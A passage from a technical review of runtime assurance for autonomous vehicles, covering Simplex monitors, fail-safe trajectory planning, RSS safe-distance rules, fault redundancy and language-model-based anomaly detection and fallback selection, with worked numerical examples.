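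Fighter aircraft already use this idea. In May 2016 the student pilot of an F-16 passed out in a turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system, Auto GCAS, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. To do this, it only had to establish that a pull-up would still work but soon would not, regardless of why the pilot had stopped flying properly.

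### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture applies this idea to software. An advanced controller, which nobody has been able to prove safe, normally drives. A baseline controller stands by to do something simple, such as brake in a straight line. A monitor checks each command from the advanced controller and switches to the baseline controller when necessary. Engineers only have to verify the monitor and the baseline controller, so they can update the advanced one without repeating the proof.

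The monitor has to switch to the baseline controller while the car is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which that controller can keep it safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes recoverable states from admissible states, which break no safety rule now. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not yet broken any safety rule but cannot avoid doing so.

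For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the boundary of the recoverable states is easy to calculate. If d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the braking the car can rely on, the state is recoverable as long as:

d ≥ v²/2b

At 15 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop, so the boundary is at 22.5 metres. The monitor checks only at intervals, so the car might cross the boundary between two checks. A common solution is to add a margin equal to the fastest possible rate of approach to the boundary multiplied by the time between checks. If the car's speed is v, its braking is b and the advanced controller is accelerating at a, the distance to the boundary shrinks at about v(1 + a/b). With a = 3 and a check every 0.2 seconds, the margin is 15 × 1.6 × 0.2, or about 5 metres, so the monitor should switch at about 27 metres.

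Other traffic makes the boundary much harder to calculate, because it depends on where everyone else might go. Engineers can compute a set of recoverable states in advance and store it, which makes the check fast. For complex systems, though, the computation may be impossible or may leave out many safe states. Alternatively, the car can simulate the escape manoeuvre from its current state and check whether it ends safely. The simulation adapts to changing surroundings, but its forecast becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer.

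*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) takes the second approach. Its monitor computes the reachable sets of the car and a moving opponent, meaning every state each could get to within a short time. If the two sets overlap, or the car's set touches an obstacle, the safety controller takes over. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, go further and show that checks during operation can replace verifying the baseline controller in advance. Even a neural network can then serve as this backup, because the system uses its commands only after checking them.

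### Switching too early

Engineers can make a monitor safer on paper by making its assumptions more pessimistic. Suppose the monitor in the example always assumes a wet road, with braking of only 2.5 metres per second squared. It then switches to the baseline controller about 52 metres from the obstacle instead of 27. If the road is dry and the baseline controller always brakes at 5, the car stops almost 30 metres short of an obstacle that the advanced controller may have been about to steer around. The system has overreacted even though every part of it worked as designed.

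The early switch would do less harm if the baseline controller braked only as hard as it had to. From 52 metres, braking at 2.2 metres per second squared is enough. Hobbs and colleagues also describe chatter, which occurs when the monitor returns control to the advanced controller as soon as the danger has passed. The advanced controller accelerates, the monitor triggers braking again, and the passengers feel a series of jolts. Designers can keep the baseline controller in charge until a separate release condition is met, or blend the two controllers' commands near the boundary.

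The developers of Auto GCAS were so concerned about needless interventions that they ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started to recover when they reached the limit of their comfort. The developers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, since an alert pilot would already have acted. One pilot said a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

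A car's monitor that waits this long can tolerate only small errors in its estimates of distance, speed and road grip. Choosing the boundary is therefore the main difficulty in the design. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the checks that need the least computation, which look only one control step ahead, become too conservative when the proof behind them covers only a small set of states.

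### Accepting a plan only with a way out

Fail-safe trajectory planning replaces the fixed baseline controller with an escape manoeuvre that the car recalculates as it drives. Much of the work comes from Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich. Althoff and Dolan tested the underlying safety check on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014). Magdici and Althoff then added an emergency manoeuvre in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*. The car always keeps this manoeuvre available and can use it to stop without a collision.

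Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* describes a version in which any planner can propose the next movement. The planner usually plans for what other road users will most likely do. A separate layer predicts everything they could legally do and calculates the growing region of road that each might occupy. It then finds the latest point on the proposed path from which the car can still escape, and attaches a stopping or evading manoeuvre there that avoids all those regions. The manoeuvre must end in an "invariably safe" state, in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place. If the layer cannot find such a manoeuvre, it rejects the proposal, and the car continues with the plan verified in the previous step, including its escape manoeuvre.

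Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary van that its planner has failed to account for. The car replans every 0.2 seconds and covers 3 metres in that time. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 22.5 metres to stop. A proposal to carry on for one more step is therefore acceptable only if the van is at least 25.5 metres away.

| Distance to the van | Needed for one more step and a stop | Decision |
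|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 25.5 m | Accept and carry on |
| 27 m | 25.5 m | Accept and carry on |
| 24 m | 25.5 m | Reject and carry out the stop verified at 27 m |

The car stops 1.5 metres from the van. A good planner would have slowed the car much earlier, making the escape manoeuvre unnecessary.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) gives a proof by induction that this always works. The car begins in a safe state with a verified escape manoeuvre. At every later step, it either finds a new plan with its own verified escape or carries out the previous escape. In both cases it follows a trajectory already shown to be safe, so the same argument applies at every step of the journey.

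The conclusion holds only if the car starts in a safe state and its predictions include everything that other road users actually do. The car must complete each check in time and be able to carry out the manoeuvre as calculated. Pek and Althoff also assume that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view.

The guarantee also covers only accidents that the car causes. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. The proof still holds if a motorcyclist following too closely hits a car that is carrying out its verified stop. Pek and Althoff see an advantage in being able to show, after a collision, that someone else broke the rules. The guarantee would not have protected the riders who ran into Zoox's cars.

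Pek's dissertation, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), reports more than 100 tests with a BMW 7-series car. In some, the main planner deliberately ignored other traffic or produced random steering and acceleration. The car carried out only verified trajectories in every test. This is strong evidence that the safety layer can contain a bad planner in real time. The tests provide little evidence about bad perception, because the moving vehicles and pedestrians in them were simulated.

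Pek also replayed recorded city traffic to see how often the layer would intervene, and concluded that the layer did not make the car overly conservative. Althoff says in TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* that the simulations showed no loss of driving performance. But recorded drivers do not react to the automated car, so a replay cannot show whether its behaviour would make them brake or cut in front of it.

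The layer does not depend on how the planner works, so researchers have since put it around newer kinds of software. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a language model to choose driving actions and computes fail-safe solutions in parallel. On a motorway, these solutions can end with the car under a cruise controller proven to keep a safe distance, so it does not have to stop in fast traffic.

### How far behind is safe

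Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules that defines when a situation is dangerous and what a car must then do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argued that road testing could not provide the necessary evidence of safety, because a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that a car causes at most one death in a billion hours, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

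The best-known rule gives the minimum distance behind another car:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max), or zero if this is negative

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula is for the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at rate a throughout its response time and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max. It compares stopping distances as in the Zoox example, but adds the rear car's acceleration.

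Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. During the response time the rear car travels 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, or about 2.8 seconds of driving at the initial speed.

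If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must brake at b_min or more after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. This rule supports another proof by induction, because every dangerous period begins at a distance from which the required response avoids a collision and ends in a safe state from which the argument can start again.

The car makes this calculation separately for each vehicle around it and obeys the strictest result. This works only because the rule does not require a lead car to speed up for a vehicle approaching from behind. Such a requirement could conflict with the need to brake for something ahead, and the car would then have to consider all the vehicles together. RSS therefore proves that the car will not run into others from behind but, like fail-safe planning, does not prove that others will not run into it.

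Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as more a way of breaking safety down into checkable conditions than a method of driving. Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on other road users following common-sense rules, and that it lacks a formal specification against which a car could verify its trajectories while driving. In their own method, they also start by predicting legal behaviour, but adjust the prediction when a particular road user breaks the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers the second objection by formalising the RSS rules for movement along the road in a computer proof system and proving that cars following them do not collide.

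### Do these distances make a car too cautious?

One objection to such rules is that they can cause hard braking in busy traffic. A gap of 56.5 metres at 45 mph encourages other drivers to move into it. If one enters 30 metres ahead at the same speed, the situation immediately becomes dangerous under the rule, and the car must brake at 4 metres per second squared. The lane change is fairly ordinary, yet the car brakes harder than in the gentler Zoox example and may have to do so again when the next driver moves in.

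Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the distance depends on the chosen assumptions. They want regulators to set the assumed values, since each one determines what a driver may expect of others. The table shows the example under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| As above | 56.5 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
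| Both changes | 22.0 m |
| As above, but the front car could stop instantly | 81.5 m |

An automated car that reacts quickly and brakes firmly can therefore follow about one second behind the vehicle ahead. But developers have to justify the smaller figure, because the average software delay that He and Shi measured would use up the whole half second before the brakes began to act.

Assumptions about other road users can also be too optimistic. If the front car in the original example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, the calculated safe distance is 5 metres too short. In the worst case allowed by the rule, the rear car would hit it at about 14 mph.

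*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2019), a later paper by Mobileye researchers, deals with hard braking more directly. It concedes that braking hard without warning can be dangerous. Conventional emergency braking acts only when a collision is one or two seconds away at the current closing speed, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second could follow two or three centimetres behind one travelling at 9.99 without triggering it. The paper proposes braking earlier and increasing the deceleration gradually. A false alarm then surprises the driver behind much less, so developers can accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed dangers.

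Like the graded response in the Zoox example, this gentler braking requires more space. Suppose braking builds up at 2 metres per second cubed to a maximum of 4 metres per second squared. By the paper's formula, a car travelling at 20 metres per second then needs a gap of 44 metres, compared with 25 if it could brake at the maximum immediately. More drivers will move into the longer gap. Regulators who set the braking values would have to weigh this against the harm from harder braking. The paper's estimate that the system could prevent about 99 per cent of front-to-rear crashes is not enough to decide the trade-off, because it depends on assumed sensor performance.

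### Planning for what might be hidden

An escape manoeuvre also has to allow for road users the car cannot see. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, cite three collisions in which another vehicle hid someone from a Waymo car. In one, in San Francisco in February 2024, a delivery truck hid a cyclist. A car that assumed every hidden area contained a vehicle about to emerge might hardly move.

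Their planner builds a tree of possible movements and checks each against two conditions. The "hope" condition requires the movement to be free of collisions if visible traffic behaves as predicted and nobody emerges from hidden areas. The "prepare" condition requires the car to still have a safe fallback at the end of the movement, whatever visible or hidden traffic does within the assumed limits. The planner chooses the best-scoring movement that meets both, taking into account that the car will soon see more of the road. If no movement qualifies, the car carries out the fallback from the previous step.

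The team tested this in a simulation of a single lane with a crest, where the car's view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. The car starts at 14 metres per second, has a target speed of 15, replans every 0.2 seconds and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. At its starting speed it needs 22.4 metres to stop, including one planning step of delay. To stop within 15 metres, it has to slow to about 11 metres per second (25 mph).

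They compared three versions of the planner, once with an empty road beyond the crest and once with a stationary vehicle there:

| Planner | Empty road | Hidden stationary vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden traffic | Keeps close to the target speed | Cannot stop in time |
| Same planner with a safety filter | Brakes hard after about 2 seconds, then accelerates rapidly until the filter intervenes again | Stops just in time |
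| Plans for both cases | Slows early and smoothly | Stops in time |

In the middle row, the filter prevents the collision but makes the car brake hard at an empty crest, because the planner keeps approaching at a speed from which only an emergency stop is safe. To avoid this, the planner has to account for what the filter will accept and slow down before the filter needs to act. Changing the filter's threshold would not solve the problem.

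The experiment is small, with one lane, no steering and perfect detection of everything in view. It shows that the method can remove this kind of overreaction, but not how it performs at a busy junction with several hidden areas, where the tree of possible movements would be much larger.

### What has to keep working after a fault

A car can carry out its escape manoeuvre only if the equipment it needs still works. Suppose it has verified that it can stop from 20 metres per second within 25 metres by braking at 8 metres per second squared. If half its braking fails, the stop takes 50 metres and the manoeuvre ends in a collision. The car can allow for this by planning every escape with only the braking that would remain after a fault. In the RSS example, a car that can brake at 8 but calculates with b_min = 4 could lose half its braking and still keep to the rule.

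The computer that stores the manoeuvre may also fail, so the part of the system that still works needs its own copy of the latest verified plan, enough power, and a working connection to the brakes and steering. Auto GCAS does not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, which is reasonable because a pilot normally flies the aircraft. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so it cannot simply switch off its fallback.

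Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, examine which equipment a Level 4 car needs after each kind of fault. Their model car has 18 main elements: eight sensors, two computers, two network paths, two power supplies and four steering and braking units. The car is meant to keep driving in a limited way after losing a sensor type, a computer, a network path or a power path. If steering or braking fails, or network delay is excessive, it only has to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

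The study sets how much of its normal performance the car must retain in each case:

| Function | To keep driving | To carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 70% | 50% |
| Localisation | 80% | 60% |
| Planning | 80% | 60% |
| Control | 90% | 80% |
| Safety and fallback functions | 100% | 100% |

A car that only needs to stop can manage with much poorer perception than one that keeps driving, but it needs nearly as much control over its brakes and steering. The fallback functions must work fully in both cases.

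Ferreira and Fallahi's model car passed when they counted its remaining capabilities as a whole, but it failed in six cases when they checked each direction separately. The worst case was measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after the radar had failed. Radar measures relative speed best, with a score of 1 in the model, compared with 0.55 for lidar and 0.40 for cameras. Fog reduces the lidar and camera scores to 0.33 and 0.18. A car with several working sensors may therefore still be unable to judge how fast it is closing on the vehicle in front.

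In the study, the car met all the requirements once it was allowed to stop, instead of driving on, after losing all its cameras, all its lidars or all its radars. Even then, designers could remove only one element outright, the rear camera, and only under some of the fault policies. Moving sensors or combining their functions gave designers more options.

All the scores are invented to demonstrate the method, so nobody should use them to decide which sensors a real car needs. The dependence on the fallback policy applies beyond this example. A developer can use less equipment by having the car stop after more kinds of fault, but the car will then stop on the road more often. The study's cost model leaves out interrupted trips, recovery and towing, and the San Francisco blackout showed that the disruption to other road users can be even greater.

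### When the input is wrong

The proofs in fail-safe planning and RSS apply to trajectories through the scene as perception describes it. If perception misses a pedestrian, the car can verify a path straight through her without any error in the calculation. The escape manoeuvre does not help, because nothing prompts the car to use it.

A smaller version of the same problem occurs when the software misjudges an object's position. If the front car in the RSS example is 3 metres closer than the software calculated, the rear car may hit it at up to 11 mph. Designers can allow for this by adding the largest expected error to the safe distance, and Pek's predictions include measurement uncertainty in a similar way. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a strip at the edge of the visible area as hidden. These margins work for errors of limited size, but a margin around a detected object doesn't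 cover one that the sensors have missed.

False input can also make a car overreact when its safety rule is correct. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 180 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second. With the same values as before, RSS requires a gap of 145 metres, so the car does not need to act. If the software reports the other vehicle's speed as negative, as in Tesla's 2021 fault, RSS treats that vehicle as oncoming and requires about 211 metres. The car must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, and the proof does not prevent this overreaction because the car is following the rule.

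Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors can still cause crashes, and propose using at least two independent systems to detect every object. If each system misses a dangerous object once in about 32,000 hours, and the misses are independent, both will miss one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours, which meets the target. Testing each system separately would then take about 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion. But if just one miss in a thousand has a shared cause, such as fog, both will fail together about once in 32 million hours, more than 30 times as often as the target allows. The reduction in test data therefore depends almost entirely on the misses being independent, which is hard to test.

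*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the Simplex idea to perception instead. The paper lists four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier, and the fourth is Uber's crash in Tempe. The backup is a geometric method that groups lidar points into obstacles without trying to identify them, because a car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. When the backup finds an obstacle that the neural network has missed and the car might hit, the safety layer takes over.

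The method is simple enough for engineers to work out which obstacles it must detect. In the paper's simplified example, it detects an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever:

y ≥ ax + b

The constants a and b depend on the lidar. Suppose a is 0.002 and b is zero, so the car detects a 10-centimetre obstacle from 50 metres away. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it can stop in time from a speed of up to 20 metres per second. A 5-centimetre obstacle is detectable only from 25 metres, so the guarantee then limits the car to about 13.5 metres per second (30 mph).

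This fills a gap in the proofs about trajectories, but only under stated conditions. The analysis assumes that data arrives on time and without loss, and it covers whether an obstacle exists, not how it will move. The response was tested in simulation by deliberately removing objects from the neural network's output. The backup relies on lidar alone, so dense smoke or a lidar fault could affect both detectors. Because the backup does not identify obstacles, it cannot distinguish an empty bag from a rock of the same size and may brake for both.

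None of these guarantees covers the moments after a collision, because the induction starts from a safe state and a car with a person underneath it is not in a safe state. Developers need a separate rule for this case, such as the one Koopman proposed after the Cruise crash.

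## Recognising an unfamiliar scene and choosing a response

Even a car with a verified escape manoeuvre must detect when its interpretation of the road is no longer reliable. Researchers have therefore built monitors that estimate how much a scene differs from those the system has handled before. Hodge and colleagues describe running such a monitor alongside the learned components throughout a system's service life. Developers must also specify in advance what the system does when the monitor raises an alert.

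### Scoring how unfamiliar a scene is

One method measures distance from the training data. A neural network converts each scene into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that similar scenes get similar lists. Engineers store the embeddings of many normal scenes and compare each new scene, x, with its closest match, y. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

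The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The Mahalanobis distance instead compares the new scene with the average of the stored ones and allows for how much each feature normally varies. For two unrelated features, it is:

d = √[((x₁ − m₁)/s₁)² + ((x₂ − m₂)/s₂)²]

Here m is a feature's average and s its standard deviation. A deviation of 5 adds little to the distance if the feature usually varies by 10, but a lot if it usually varies by 1.

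Another method trains several networks separately and measures how much they disagree. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that an object is a pedestrian at 90, 10, 80, 20 and 50 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, but the standard deviation of 32 percentage points shows that the networks learned different things about such objects. The method fails when all five make the same mistake, which is quite likely if they were trained on the same data.

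A third method uses reconstruction error. A network learns to compress normal images into a few hundred numbers and rebuild them. It should rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests something new. But the error also depends on how complicated the image is. The network may rebuild a strange but plain object, such as a white trailer across the road, better than an ordinary street full of leaves.

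### Setting the threshold

Engineers can set the alarm threshold using scenes in which the system drove safely. Suppose they score 99 such scenes, none of which they used to build the detector, and rank them from least to most unusual. If they take the 95th score as the threshold, a new normal scene has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it. This method is a simple form of conformal prediction, and it works for any distribution of scores as long as new scenes come from the same conditions as the 99. It does not limit how many dangerous scenes the detector misses.

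Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, used a similar threshold, but without the formal guarantee. They tested several detectors on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. Some scenes were modelled on documented failures, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The table applies their measured rates to 10,000 scenes, of which 100 are unusual.

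| Detector | Unusual scenes found | Unusual scenes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of a text description, large model (Mistral) | 95 | 5 | 495 |
| Embedding of a text description, small model (MPNet) | 69 | 31 | 495 |
| Embedding of the image itself (CLIP) | 86 | 14 | 495 |
| GPT-4V, which looks at the image and reasons in words | 89 | 11 | 990 |

The three embedding detectors all have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but the small text model misses six times as many unusual scenes as the large one. Even with the best detector, only 95 of the 590 alarms are correct, and the share would be smaller on real roads, where unusual scenes are much rarer.

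A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is also much too high for a car that checks the road ten times a second. If the checks were independent, there would be a false alarm every two seconds on average. Consecutive images are similar, so the alarms would come in clusters, but there would still be many. A rate of one in 10,000 would mean a false alarm about every 17 minutes. To guarantee that rate by the conformal method, engineers would need at least 9,999 normal scenes, and the system would miss more unusual scenes because the threshold would be higher.

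### Familiar objects in a misleading scene

A truck carrying traffic lights to a building site is a documented problem for self-driving software. The truck and the lights are both familiar objects, and perception may detect them correctly, but the software can still treat the lights as signals the car must obey. Researchers call such a scene a semantic anomaly because its meaning is unusual even if it looks ordinary.

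Monitors that check a car's perception are poorly suited to this problem. In the CARLA tests, two monitors that looked for unfamiliar inputs to the car's object detector found only 40 per cent of the unusual scenes. They can warn that the object detector may be unreliable, but it may be working well in these scenes.

An image can also look strange when nothing important has changed. Sinha and colleagues recalibrated the image-based detector using only routes that never passed the unusual objects, which made the other streets new to it. Its false-alarm rate rose from 5 to 57 per cent because it reacted to small visual differences between streets. A calibrated threshold can therefore fail quickly when conditions change.

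These problems led researchers to try language models. A description such as "traffic lights on a truck" omits the colour of the buildings and the angle of the sun but keeps the relation between the objects. Language models have learned from text that trucks carry goods and that a traffic light being transported does not control traffic, so they may interpret the scene correctly without a driving example of it. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can do this directly from camera images. However, they take much longer to produce a reasoned answer than a car at full speed can safely wait.

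### AESOP: a quick check and a slower judgement

Sinha and colleagues' AESOP system deals with this delay by separating detection from judgement. Before a trip, it stores embeddings of scenes that the vehicle has handled safely. During the trip, an object detector lists the objects in the camera image, a small language model converts the list into an embedding, and the system compares it with the stored ones. Detection and embedding together took about 0.05 seconds on a computer designed for robots.

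If the scene is too unusual, AESOP sends a description of it to a larger language model. This model decides whether the vehicle can continue or should use one of several fallbacks engineers have defined, such as landing a drone in a particular field.

The planner has to keep those fallbacks available while it waits. At every step it calculates the normal path and a recovery path to each of the chosen safe regions. All the paths begin with the same control command, so following the normal path for one more step does not rule out the recoveries. The recovery paths also stay identical to one another for as long as the larger model might take to respond. Fail-safe planning similarly keeps one escape path ready, but AESOP keeps several and chooses between them later.

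The vehicle usually slows down while it waits. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second detects something odd ahead and must wait 1.5 seconds for an answer. If it keeps its speed during the wait and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it travels 45 metres before stopping. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared during the wait and then brakes equally hard, it travels about 35 metres.

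The team compared AESOP with two other planners in 500 simulated drone flights. One planned a recovery only after the language model had answered, and reached the chosen safe region in 15 per cent of flights. The other always kept recovery paths ready but did not allow for the language model's delay, and succeeded in 23 per cent. AESOP succeeded in every flight. This is strong evidence for planning around the delay, although the test measured whether the drone reached the region the model chose, not whether the choice was right.

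The result also depends on the answer arriving in time. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds, but GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average when reasoning step by step. For flights with a real drone, the team used GPT-3.5, which took about three seconds. In one of those flights, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the quick check, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned.

The driving tests covered only the quick check, on simulated images and written scenes. The closest evidence on the larger model's judgement comes from written scenes for a flying taxi, where GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89 per cent of dangerous anomalies and 10 per cent of harmless ones. If these rates also applied to the 590 alarms from the best detector in the table, the larger model would reduce the false alarms from 495 to about 50. It would also dismiss about 10 of the 95 correct alarms, so missed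 dangers would rise from 5 to about 15.

### FORTRESS: finding somewhere to go

AESOP can only choose from fallbacks that engineers have placed on the map. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that looks for new ones during the trip. Engineers describe a type of place in words, such as "vacant road shoulders", and a vision-language model marks matching points in the camera image. FORTRESS uses depth measurements to convert these points into positions, which it stores in case it needs a fallback.

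FORTRESS also prepares for hazards that aren't marked on a map. A language model lists about ten general hazards for the setting, such as "near human" or "high temperature". The system then measures the distance in embedding space between each hazard and the descriptions of known safe scenes, and sets a minimum distance that nearly all of those scenes exceed. During a fallback, it treats a place as unsafe if its description is closer to any hazard than that minimum. For example, a ladder might pass this test, but a person on a ladder would be too close to "worker injury".

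The system does the slow preparation before a separate monitor raises the alarm. After the alarm, it only has to check nearby places against the thresholds and plan a path to one of the stored positions. If it finds no safe path, it tries another position. On a real drone, the preparation took several seconds for each step, but the check took 0.011 seconds and the path planning took 1.3 seconds.

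In a simulated city, FORTRESS found safe paths to a roof landing in more than 90 per cent of cases. The team compared it with two adapted systems that used the same method of finding landing places. The adapted AESOP planned paths too close to hazards such as fire engines and people. The other system kept four metres from every object, harmless or not, and often found no path. Treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous can therefore leave a vehicle without a fallback.

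The driving tests of FORTRESS used only written scene descriptions. Its best version recognised 83 per cent of the dangerous scenes and wrongly rejected 2 per cent of the safe ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model that answered each question directly, recognised 88 per cent but wrongly rejected 15 per cent. The embedding model that performed best for driving was the worst of the three reported for a legged robot, where it recognised only 51 per cent of dangers. Developers therefore cannot assume that a good result in one setting will carry over to another.

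A car would also need to refresh its stored positions constantly. The drone's system took 5.8 seconds to find them, and a car at 15 metres per second travels 87 metres in that time. A gap on the shoulder 50 metres ahead would be behind the car before the system had stored it. Ganai and colleagues say that their goals are stationary, so the method does not yet cover a fallback such as merging into a lane of moving traffic.

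### AutoAgent0: checking plans and recovering

*AutoAgent0* (2026) presents a system that can work with several existing driving models without retraining them. A separate object detector describes the scene, and a rule-based checker gives each proposed path a score:

score = C × D × P × (5T + 5G + 2L) / 12

C is 0 if the path leads to a predicted collision, D falls if the path ends off the driving lanes, and P is 0 if the path comes too close to a pedestrian. The other terms reward keeping enough time between the car and other road users (T), making progress (G) and staying in lane (L). A path passes if it scores 0.43 or more. A path that scores zero on any two of T, G and L fails, because it gets at most 5/12 (0.42). But a path that comes too close in time to another vehicle can still score 0.58 and pass, as long as the checker predicts no collision.

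If every path fails, a vision-language model chooses from up to 15 manoeuvres, including waiting, creeping forward, reversing and passing an obstacle in the next lane. Ordinary software works out the exact path, and the checker scores it. If that path fails too, the model receives the reason and can choose again, but the car brakes after three failed attempts.

The team tested the system on Fail2Drive, a set of 200 simulated routes with rare hazards. The table shows the effect of adding each part to one driving model. A route counts as successful if the car finishes it without a collision or other serious fault.

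| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per 100 routes | Fallbacks per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 44.5 | – |
| With the path checker | 60.0% | 9.5 | Not available |
| With corrected scene information as well | 74.0% | 5.0 | 54.2 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 14.5 | 20.3 |

The checker prevents most collisions but, on its own, leaves many cars stuck. Recovery manoeuvres get them moving again and reduce the number of fallbacks, because a car that has passed an obstacle no longer keeps triggering the checker. However, they also nearly triple the number of collisions. Compared with the version that only brakes, the full system has about nine more successful routes per 100 and about nine more collisions. On a real road, that would be a bad trade-off unless the collisions were very minor.

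Even the full system needed a fallback about every 49 metres. This shows how much the driving model relied on help, but not how often fallbacks would happen in service, because the routes contain far more hazards than ordinary roads. In tests on a second, more realistic simulator, the system raised the same driving model's success rate from 49 to 64 per cent. It also made some of the driving rougher, as the share that stayed within limits for comfortable acceleration and turning fell from 93 to 76 per cent.

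All these tests took place in simulation, and the simulator paused while the vision-language model chose a manoeuvre. Anthropic's Opus 5 typically took 4.2 seconds to answer. A car at 15 metres per second would travel 63 metres in that time. If it slowed at 2 metres per second squared while waiting, it would travel 45 metres and still be moving at about 7 metres per second. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results therefore do not demonstrate protection during a real delay, and that a vehicle would need separate low-level safety control.

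### Ordered fallbacks and how often they occur

Another approach gives the system a fixed list of fallbacks to try in order. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) tested this approach on simulated robot tasks in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*. No one has tested this design in driving, so the results apply to cars only indirectly.

At each step, a learned model estimates the progress and collision risk of up to 16 possible actions and ranks them. A separate filter, which the learned model cannot override, removes any action that breaks fixed rules on matters such as collisions, speed and stopping distance. If no action is left, the robot stops. It can then reverse to the last state where it had an allowed action, search again among more options, and finally ask a person to take over.

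The team also trained the model to make its risk estimates match actual collision rates: of the actions given a 70 per cent risk of collision, about 70 per cent should lead to one. This training reduced the average gap between predicted and actual risk from 14 to 4 percentage points but barely changed how well the model ranked the actions. A model can therefore rank actions well by risk and still give misleading figures to any rule that compares the risk with a fixed limit.

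Zhong and colleagues argue that developers should report how often a system uses its fallbacks alongside its collision rate, because a robot that constantly stops can look very safe. They ran 600 trials of each version:

| Version | Tasks completed | Collisions | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or ranking | 54% | 18% | 0% |
| Filter only | 55% | 4% | 11% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% | 0% |
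| Filter and ranking | 62% | 3% | 8% |

The filter accounts for most of the reduction in collisions. Adding the ranking seems to make fallbacks less frequent, because the robot more often avoids actions that lead to a dead end. But the difference between 11 and 8 per cent is only about 18 trials in 600 and could be due to chance.

This measure would also be useful for driverless cars. Ideally, it would be reported per kilometre, along with the duration and location of each stop, because one car that blocks a junction for an hour can matter more than twenty brief slowdowns. The FORTRESS experiments cannot be used to calculate it because they start after the alarm.

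The order of the list would also have to change. A robot arm can usually stop at once without harming anyone, but a car in a fast lane may be safer if it slows down and continues to the shoulder. After a collision like Cruise's, the car should stay still. A car therefore needs different lists for different situations, and it must recognise its situation to choose the right list.

### Confident errors

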